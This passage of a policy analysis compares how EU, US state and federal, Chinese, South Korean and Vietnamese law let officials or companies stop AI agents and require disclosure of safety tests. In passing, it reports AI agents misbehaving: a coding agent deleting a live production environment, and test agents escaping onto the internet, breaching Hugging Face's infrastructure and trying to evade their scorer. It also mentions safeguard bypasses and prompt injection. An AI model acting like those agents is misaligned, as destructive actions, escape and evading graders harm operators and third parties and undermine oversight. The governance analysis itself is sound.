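National market-surveillance authorities, which police product safety, hold most of the powers to stop an AI system. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority requires the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and if any of them does, Article 81 lets the Commission settle the dispute.

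Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers. The Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so only a recall would stop agents that customers are already running.

This procedure is for products, and it is slow compared with software that can send hundreds of emails in an hour. Except in urgent cases, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The authority can set a deadline shorter than 15 working days, but it still acts through the company.

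Article 79 also applies to few systems for now. According to a recital of the Act, in the copy published by Springlex, the procedure covers high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that both break the transparency rules and present a risk. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, an authority can currently use the procedure only against the last two groups. The authority cannot use it against an agent that books the wrong flights but discloses that it is an AI system.

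Three related powers will matter once the high-risk duties apply. Article 80 allows an authority to challenge a provider that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Article 82 allows an authority to require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This is useful for agents, because an agent could pass every required test and still be harmful. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as missing technical documentation or database registration. If the provider doesn't correct them, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A provider that breaches its disclosure duties could therefore have its agent taken off the market.

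Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power to request, where necessary and appropriate, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same article allows the Commission to request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it sets no such threshold for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A recall could disable every agent built on the model, including agents that had caused no problems.

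Under Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice, model companies that sign the code agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they do not, they must take steps that may include holding the model back, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it. Each company makes that judgement using criteria it has written in advance, so the strictness of the commitment depends a great deal on the company.

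| Rule | Who acts | What stops | Applicable on 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The person whom the deployer assigns | The running system | No |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Its own use of the system | No |
| Article 20 | The provider | The product, for some or all customers | No |
| Article 79 | The company, on a national authority's order | Sale or use of the system | Yes, but only for breaches of duties that already apply |
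| Articles 80, 82 and 83 | The company, on a national authority's order | Sale or use of the system | Not in practice |
| Article 93(1)(c) | The model provider, at the Commission's request | Availability or use of the model | Yes |
| Code, Measure 4.2 | The model provider | Development, sale or use of the model | Yes, for signatories of the safety chapter |

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy began on 2 August 2026. Model providers' duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not fine providers until then.

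Which authority supervises an agent depends on who developed its underlying model. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising an agent if its provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model, with exceptions such as systems related to the products in Annex I. The travel agent runs on a rented model, so a national authority supervises the agent, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the agent overspends because the model ignores an instruction and the scaffold lets the request through, the AI Office is responsible for the model's failure and the national authority for the scaffold's.

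For the agents it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and require access to the system. It can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to judge compliance. This power partly fills a gap in most stop rules, which don't specify what a company must preserve. Companies that ignore the Office's orders risk daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

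The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments in these cases, including the parties' names, so a buyer can check whether any of them name the agent's provider. Finding none would mean little yet, because enforcement was only four months old on 4 December 2026 and the AI Office may take up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. National supervision also started late, and the Omnibus mentions delays in setting up the national bodies.

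### Whether the Act fits agents

Legislators wrote the Act before capable agents were on sale, and critics say it suits agents poorly. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act's oversight rules assume people can follow what a system is doing and then halt or reverse it. Agents act faster than people can follow, place orders that nobody can cancel, and may have no safe state to return to. In their view, Article 14 treats halting as simple and relies on human attention, but real control depends on technical means such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

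One of their examples is Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that, by their account, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Pressing a stop button after the deletion would not have restored the environment. The example also points to a problem that better wording in Article 14 would not fix. Coding agents are not normally classed as high-risk, so the article would not have covered Kiro even if it had already taken effect.

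Gardhouse and Oueslati find similar problems in the testing rules. The Act requires providers to measure accuracy, which assumes that there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed against fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is right. The Act names attacks such as poisoned training data but omits prompt injection, one of the main ways to hijack an agent. A provider could therefore produce a complete technical file that contains little information about how its agent fails.

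In its published answer, the Commission says that the existing definitions are sufficient, that its views on agents are "only preliminary", and that the AI Office will consider further strategies if needed. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help, including with evaluating agents' safety and security. None of this addresses the objection about irreversible actions.

People who advise companies on compliance offer a better reply. Nannini and colleagues regard the absence of a rule for agents as a deliberate choice, since a law that regulates functions does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Bristows accepts that many actions cannot be undone and that busy staff approve requests without checking them. It suggests controlling each action instead of the whole system. Routine steps would run and be logged, significant ones would wait for a named approver, and the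 most serious would need sign-off or never run. Article 14 allows this because it calls for measures that match the system's risks and autonomy and lets the provider build them in, so the claim that the Act relies on human attention is overstated. The complaint about safe states is stronger, because controls on individual actions reduce the number of bad payments or emails but do not establish what to do about those already sent.

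Nannini and colleagues conclude that, even on the sympathetic reading, a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Taken literally, this conclusion would keep some agents out of sensitive uses altogether once the duties apply.

The missing detail is most likely to appear in harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one after its official publication is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and others on risk management and cybersecurity. According to Nannini and colleagues, only the standard on quality management had completed its public consultation at the start of 2026, and the drafters aimed to finish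 in the last quarter of the year. In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati urged the Commission to ensure that the standards address agents explicitly, starting with how a provider can meet the oversight duty at all. They also want the AI Office to issue guidance for model companies, whose duties already apply, including on what these companies must do about harm that arises between several agents when no single output is dangerous.

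## Finding the duties in United States law

If the employer in the Copenhagen case moved its office to San Francisco, it would have even less law to rely on. The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The nearest substitutes are three state laws on companies that train the most powerful models. California's already applies, New York's starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts in stages in 2027 and 2028. All three require these companies to publish some information about safety assessments of their models, but none covers the company that built the AI travel agent or lets an official switch a model off.

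### Who trained the model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers". The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines them as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is ten times the threshold at which EU law presumes high-impact capabilities. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that would interest a buyer fall on large frontier developers.

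New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The computing total includes fine-tuning and other later changes to an existing model. But California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, so on the most natural reading, a company that slightly adjusts somebody else's huge model doesn't qualify.

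The travel-software company and the employer therefore fall outside all three laws. The duties stay with the company that trained the underlying model. Under these laws, that company "deploys" the model when it lets others use it or combine it with their own software. A company that trains a frontier model and also sells an agent built on it must comply, but only as the model's developer.

Outsiders usually can't see how much computing a company used. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

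Buyers will have a quicker check once New York and Illinois publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but contains nothing about safety tests. If the model company is on a list, a buyer will know that it must also make the more useful disclosures.

### What the developer must publish about testing

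A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The framework includes the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and response to incidents. The company must review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

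The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else the company did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. A smaller frontier developer can leave out the tests and list only basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions.

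The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the risks that a buyer of an agent wants to know about. A risk counts only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The last two are dangers of agents, so a developer has good reason to test its model with tools. An agent that buys a €900 fare against instructions falls far below the threshold, even if it does so for every employee in the firm.

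OpenAI's published results for ChatGPT Agent on prompt injection and on asking for confirmation therefore mostly go beyond what these laws require. California only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

Tying reports to a model's release leaves another gap. A developer could put a model it has already released into a new scaffold with a payment tool, then argue that it owes no new report because the model is neither new nor substantially modified. Yet a different scaffold can change how often an agent fails. Each framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so a buyer can at least look that up.

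Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. The difference will probably matter only if New York's regulator decides to insist on it.

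It is unclear whether Illinois's transparency reports become compulsory in 2027 or 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's general start date and 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, also puts transparency reporting in 2028. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, sets no separate date for these reports, which suggests that they start with the rest of the law in 2027. McDermott's reading makes more sense for the test summaries, because they describe assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. The difference matters little, because California and New York will require nearly identical reports from the same companies by then.

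### What only officials see

Companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. In all three states, large frontier developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. The requirement would cover OpenAI's long-running internal model, which posted its results on a public GitHub page, if OpenAI had assessed it for catastrophic risk.

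Incident reports are confidential too. The three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
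- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An episode from July 2026 shows how much these definitions leave open to argument. Perez reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out onto the open internet during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in at a software company would not normally meet any of the first three definitions, which require physical injury or catastrophic harm. Whether it meets the fourth is debatable. The agents did try to evade the automated scorer that graded them, but a lawyer could dispute whether a scorer counts as the developer's monitoring, whether the test was designed to provoke deception,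 and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI had reported the episode to California, the public might not have found out.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on 4 December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | Enacted; applies in stages from 1 January 2027 |
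| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
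| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for most breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Official power to stop a model | None | None | None |

The developer must send the 24-hour report to the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police. This is the closest these laws come to an emergency procedure, and it requires the developer only to disclose the danger.

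California, New York and Illinois will publish anonymised incident totals in annual reports. The first reports are due on 1 January 2027 in California, 1 January 2028 in New York and 1 January 2029 in Illinois. New York may also expand its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power as broad, and the Act suggests using it to collect more information after incidents or to require companies to submit their frameworks.

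### Who checks the developer's claims

Of the three states, only Illinois will require a check from outside the company. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor with experience of frontier-model safety from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

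The engrossed bill lets the auditor see the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy.

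The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and its own framework, and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to rerun any safety tests. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and no evidence about an agent that another company built on it.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. These auditors must have technical expertise and remain independent of the companies they assess. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office,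 which wrote the bill, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

SB 813 could help buyers of agents because it covers any "AI system or model", with no computing threshold. Once the agency has designated some organisations, the travel-software company could ask one to assess the whole agent, including its payment tool, and the employer could refuse to buy without an assessment. The company would have a legal reason to agree, because if someone later sued over harm the agent caused, the court could treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

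A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the digest on CalMatters. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a system or model needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* adds that auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws build the infrastructure for later audit requirements. That seems plausible, but a buyer cannot rely on either law in December 2026.

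### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not face the $1 million penalty. That sum is modest even for a large developer. It is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for counting as large, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for most breaches of its high-risk duties. A buyer who relied on a misleading report cannot sue under SB 53, which gives private parties no right of action over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

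Employees have stronger rights under SB 53, which bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Employees who face retaliation can sue and ask a court for an immediate order. These reports may become the main way officials learn about breaches, because much of the other evidence stays inside the company.

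In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. That February, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

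A lack of news about incidents or penalties is poor evidence that companies are complying, because incident reports are confidential and the first annual totals are not yet due. However, large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so anyone can compare what a company committed to in its framework for a model at a given level of risk with what it describes in its transparency report. A mismatch might be a breach of SB 53, or it might come from vague wording in the framework, which the company wrote and will read in its own favour.

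### How close state law comes to a stop

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and neither law lets officials order a shutdown. Officials who receive an incident report can review it and share it with other parts of government. If a model were still causing harm when the report arrived, they would have to persuade the developer to act or find authority in another law.

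The duty to follow the framework indirectly creates a limited duty to stop a model. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. If a company writes that it will withdraw a model in certain circumstances and then fails to do so, California can seek up to $1 million. But the company chooses those circumstances and can change them if it publishes its reasons. The withdrawal commitments in the EU's Code of Practice have the same weakness.

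From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the rule does not authorise officials to shut down a model whose developer lacks a current statement. The specific penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid fees. Daily penalties for a full year would total $365,000.

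California nearly required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The legislature passed this requirement in SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener, but Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Broadband Breakfast attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Wiener left both the shutdown requirement and third-party audits out of SB 53. Illinois has since revived the audits, but none of the three states has revived the shutdown requirement.

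California has one binding requirement to stop using an AI system, which is why its AI Transparency Act is among the seven instruments on Perez's list. The Act covers labelling of AI-generated images, video and sound. A large provider that licenses its system to another company must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to embed a hidden label in what it generates. Under the Act as enacted in 2024, a provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

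This rule specifies a trigger, a deadline and a company that must act, which is more than the frontier laws do. But it barely addresses dangerous behaviour. A licensee whose agent drained customers' accounts could keep its licence under this rule as long as the labels still worked. Two more laws from the 2026 session, SB 1000 and AB 2713, widened the Act's reach, but they still concern information about where content comes from.

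### Federal orders and agreements

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to disclose safety tests of AI models or to stop the models in an emergency. In mid-November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed emergency shutdown powers among the proposals awaiting lawmakers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws.

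President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, from early June 2026, acknowledges the risks of frontier models and agents but does not close this gap. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Perez, the order does not specify who may halt a deployment. Its firmest provision tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, which applies only after the harm has occurred.

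Government access to models before release therefore depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and these carried over when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined. The agreements give buyers no right to see what officials find.

Voluntary agreements can still give the government influence over a release. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, though it complained about doing so, and released the model in July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to the access agreements. But the agreements gave the government no way to force a delay if OpenAI had refused, so the episode is better evidence of the company's willingness to cooperate than of a government power to stop a release.

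The government used compulsion against Anthropic in the same month. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with added classifiers (filters that detect certain kinds of request) that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. The directive's ban on foreign nationals also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

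The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

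Perez treats the case as proof that the United States can stop a model without a law designed for the purpose. The directive was far faster than the EU's ordinary product-safety procedure, but export controls were poorly suited to the problem. They depend on who receives a technology, so the order targeted foreigners, even though a bypass is just as dangerous when an American uses it.

The models returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and on 1 July it made Fable 5 available worldwide again. In practice, Anthropic had to fix a specific fault before resuming service, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, but Anthropic's customers had no published order to consult.

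The withdrawal left businesses that had built agents on Fable 5 without the model for more than two weeks, wherever they were and however safely their agents behaved. If the Copenhagen agent had run on Fable 5, the withdrawal could have interrupted a booking partway through. None of the state laws would have required Anthropic or the travel-software company to finish or reverse the booking, and the employer cannot check the directive's terms because they are unpublished.

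## Finding the duties in China, South Korea and Vietnam

Officials in China, South Korea and Vietnam can order a company to stop an AI service or system, which none of the three American frontier laws allows. A buyer who wants to see safety tests gets much less help, because any assessments or documentation these countries call for go mainly to the authorities. The stop provisions also give the employer in the Copenhagen case no right to see how its agent performed.

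Perez's survey compares what the laws provide rather than how authorities enforce them, so officials may never have used some of the powers he lists.

### China's rules on generative AI

China's general rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that builds an agent only for its own staff. A company that offers a model through a programming interface counts as a provider, so the rules can apply to both the model company and the travel-software company. They don't specify whether a product sold only to employers is a service to "the public".

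Suppose the employer opens an office in Shanghai, and the travel agent writes something illegal in an email to a hotel. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further) and report to the authorities. This duty doesn't apply if the agent buys a €900 fare against instructions, because a plane ticket isn't content. Even when the duty applies, the agent can keep booking flights once the illegal text is removed.

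The second paragraph of Article 14 requires the provider to act against users who break the law, for example by warning them, limiting functions or cutting off their service. The provider must also keep the records and report the case. This duty would help if an employee used the agent for fraud, but not if the agent misbehaved on its own.

Article 21 gives regulators a wider power that isn't limited to illegal content. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets the penalty, they can warn it or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Article 13 requires providers to offer "safe, stable, and sustained services", so a regulator could perhaps treat repeated overspending by an agent as a breach. The order would still apply to the whole service, and Article 21 has no rule for a half-finished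 booking.

Foreign services face another kind of stop, which Perez doesn't count. Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator has the relevant bodies take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. That would probably mean blocking access from China, so an agent that runs on a foreign model could fail there while still working in other countries.

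### Human-like services

A second set of rules took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, and is aimed mainly at AI companions. Article 2 excludes work assistants, customer service and similar products that involve no such interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. The travel agent is therefore outside these rules, but a virtual companion that also books trips could be covered.

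These measures go further than the 2023 rules. Article 10 requires providers to set safety requirements for every stage of a service's life, including its termination, and to introduce safeguards at the same time as the functions they protect. A provider that gave its companion access to a payment card couldn't leave the spending controls for a later update. If a provider finds that a user is suffering or facing a major financial loss, Article 13 requires it to step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

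Article 24 contains the main duty to restrict or stop a service. A provider that discovers a major risk in its service must take measures such as limiting functions or ending the service to users, and must keep the relevant records. The version Perez uses translates the trigger as a "security" threat, while Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) calls it a "safety" risk. The Chinese word covers both, so the duty probably isn't limited to hacking. But the duty applies only if the provider itself discovers the risk, and the provider can choose a restriction that leaves the service running.

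If authorities find a sizeable risk, or an incident has occurred, Article 29 lets them summon the head of the company, and the company must then fix the problem. Article 30 applies when a provider breaks the rules and no other law covers the breach. Authorities first warn the company or order corrections, and may have it suspend new registrations or other services. If it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service. For a large company, that order would matter far more than the fines, which range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) and can reach 200,000 yuan if the breach has harmed people's life or health.

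Under Article 19, users can also leave the service by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, and the provider must then end it promptly without trying to keep the conversation going. This would only partly stop an agent, because ending a conversation does not necessarily cancel a payment.

### What Chinese providers file and what they publish

Most of the information that these two sets of rules require goes to officials.

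| What the provider supplies | When | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and algorithm filing (2023, Article 17) | If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people | Matters set by separate state rules | Regulators |
| Explanations during an inspection (2023, Article 19) | When regulators ask | Training data, its labelling and how the algorithm works | Inspectors, who must protect trade secrets |
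| Safety assessment report (2026, Articles 22 and 23) | At launch, after major changes, at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or if serious risks arise | Safeguards, training data, emergency response, users, complaints and repairs | The provincial internet regulator, which shares information with other departments |
| Description of the service (2023, Article 10) | No date given | Intended users, occasions and uses, but no test results | The public |

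The first row probably doesn't apply to an agent that only books business trips. It more likely applies to a general chatbot, so the model company may have to file even if the travel-software company does not.

China's safety report on human-like services comes closest to a test of the whole product. A provider must reassess its service when it adds related features or when new technology changes the service significantly. It is arguable whether California's law requires this. The Chinese report must cover how the provider recognises and handles users in crisis, but the list of required topics doesn't specifically mention prompt injection or unauthorised purchases.

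Provincial regulators review these reports every year. They can order a new assessment if a provider failed to carry one out properly, and can inspect its premises if necessary. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing. These measures do not require providers to publish the reports, so a Chinese developer that publishes detailed test results is going beyond them.

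Two documents from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, add technical detail. TC260-003, from February 2024, contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services. According to Perez, authorities assess services against these requirements at filing. TC260-003 is a committee document rather than a national standard, although it states that providers "must follow" it. It doesn't require anyone to be able to halt a model or a service. It provides for suspending service only to a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in one day.

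TC260-005, a set of ethics and safety guidelines from May 2026, is more relevant to AI agents. It calls for people to keep control of AI and for service providers to establish "emergency intervention mechanisms". But the guidelines aren't binding, and Perez's account of them relies on a translation of the committee's explanation rather than on the guidelines themselves.

### China's policy on AI agents

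China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued a policy specifically on AI agents on 8 May 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this is the first time China has treated agents as a separate subject of regulation rather than as one more use of language models.

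According to an edited machine translation from Sinocism, the document defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. It describes safety and reliability as "bottom-line requirements" for their development, and calls for tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. Recovery is a useful addition because the stop duties in China's binding rules don't specify how to repair what an agent has already done.

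These are goals, not duties that a buyer could enforce. The document is a set of "implementation opinions", which Chinese ministries normally use to set policy. Its passage on tools doesn't name a company that must build them or a penalty for failing to do so. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the opinions as "high-level". They could still lead to binding rules, since they support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Until such standards apply, the opinions don't oblige the travel agent's provider to disclose a safety test or build a way to stop the agent.

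### South Korea's two Framework Acts

South Korea has had a shutdown clause since June 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply with the request unless it has good cause not to.

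The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides services with it. In the travel case, that could mean the model company, the travel-software company or the employer. This breadth helps when several companies control parts of an agent, though the clause doesn't say which one should act first. The conditions that trigger a request are much narrower. They could cover an agent that gave hospital patients the wrong doses, but not one that emptied the company's travel budget.

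Article 60's bigger weakness is that it doesn't oblige anyone to prepare for a request. The science and technology minister may publish minimum protection measures, including ways to shut a system down from outside, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company might therefore have no quick way to carry out a lawful request, and could argue that this was good cause for not complying.

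Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated organisation supports it. Spreading it could save time when, say, the transport ministry is first to notice a danger, but only if its staff already know whom to call and what to ask for.

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026, puts one minister in charge of investigations and corrective orders. Companies that ignore an order can be fined. The act covers companies that develop AI and those that build products on it, so both the model company and the travel-software company count as operators. The employer, which only uses the product, probably doesn't count as one.

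Article 32 applies only to systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister. Article 34 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Operators must have plans for managing risk, explaining the system and protecting users, assign people to oversee it, and keep documents showing that they have done these things. An agent that ranks job applicants is much more likely to count as high-impact than one that books flights.

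Neither article gives buyers a general right to these documents. Article 40 lets the minister demand data or send investigators if a breach is discovered or suspected, or if someone reports or complains of one. A rejected job applicant's complaint could therefore prompt an investigation, even if the applicant never sees the agent's test results.

If the minister finds a breach, they can order the operator to end or correct it. For example, if a recruitment agent has no human overseer, the provider might have to take it off the market until it appoints one. But if the provider has met all its duties and the agent suddenly starts sending wrong rejections, there may be no breach to correct. The Act gives the minister no separate power to halt a running system, and it doesn't expressly require providers to build in a way to stop one.

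Officials could in principle use the older Act to stop a dangerous system and the newer one to have its provider fix the fault. The newer Act mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a clause that funds research into how it might work.

### Vietnam's division of responsibility

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, is clearer about who must act. Perez considers it the most complete division of stop responsibilities in any national law he examined. Article 12 applies after a serious incident:

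| Who | What they must or may do |
|---|---|
| Developers and providers | Promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authority |
| Deployers and users | Record the incident, report it promptly and help with the repair |
| Authorities | Receive and verify reports, guide the response and, when necessary, require suspension, recall or reassessment |

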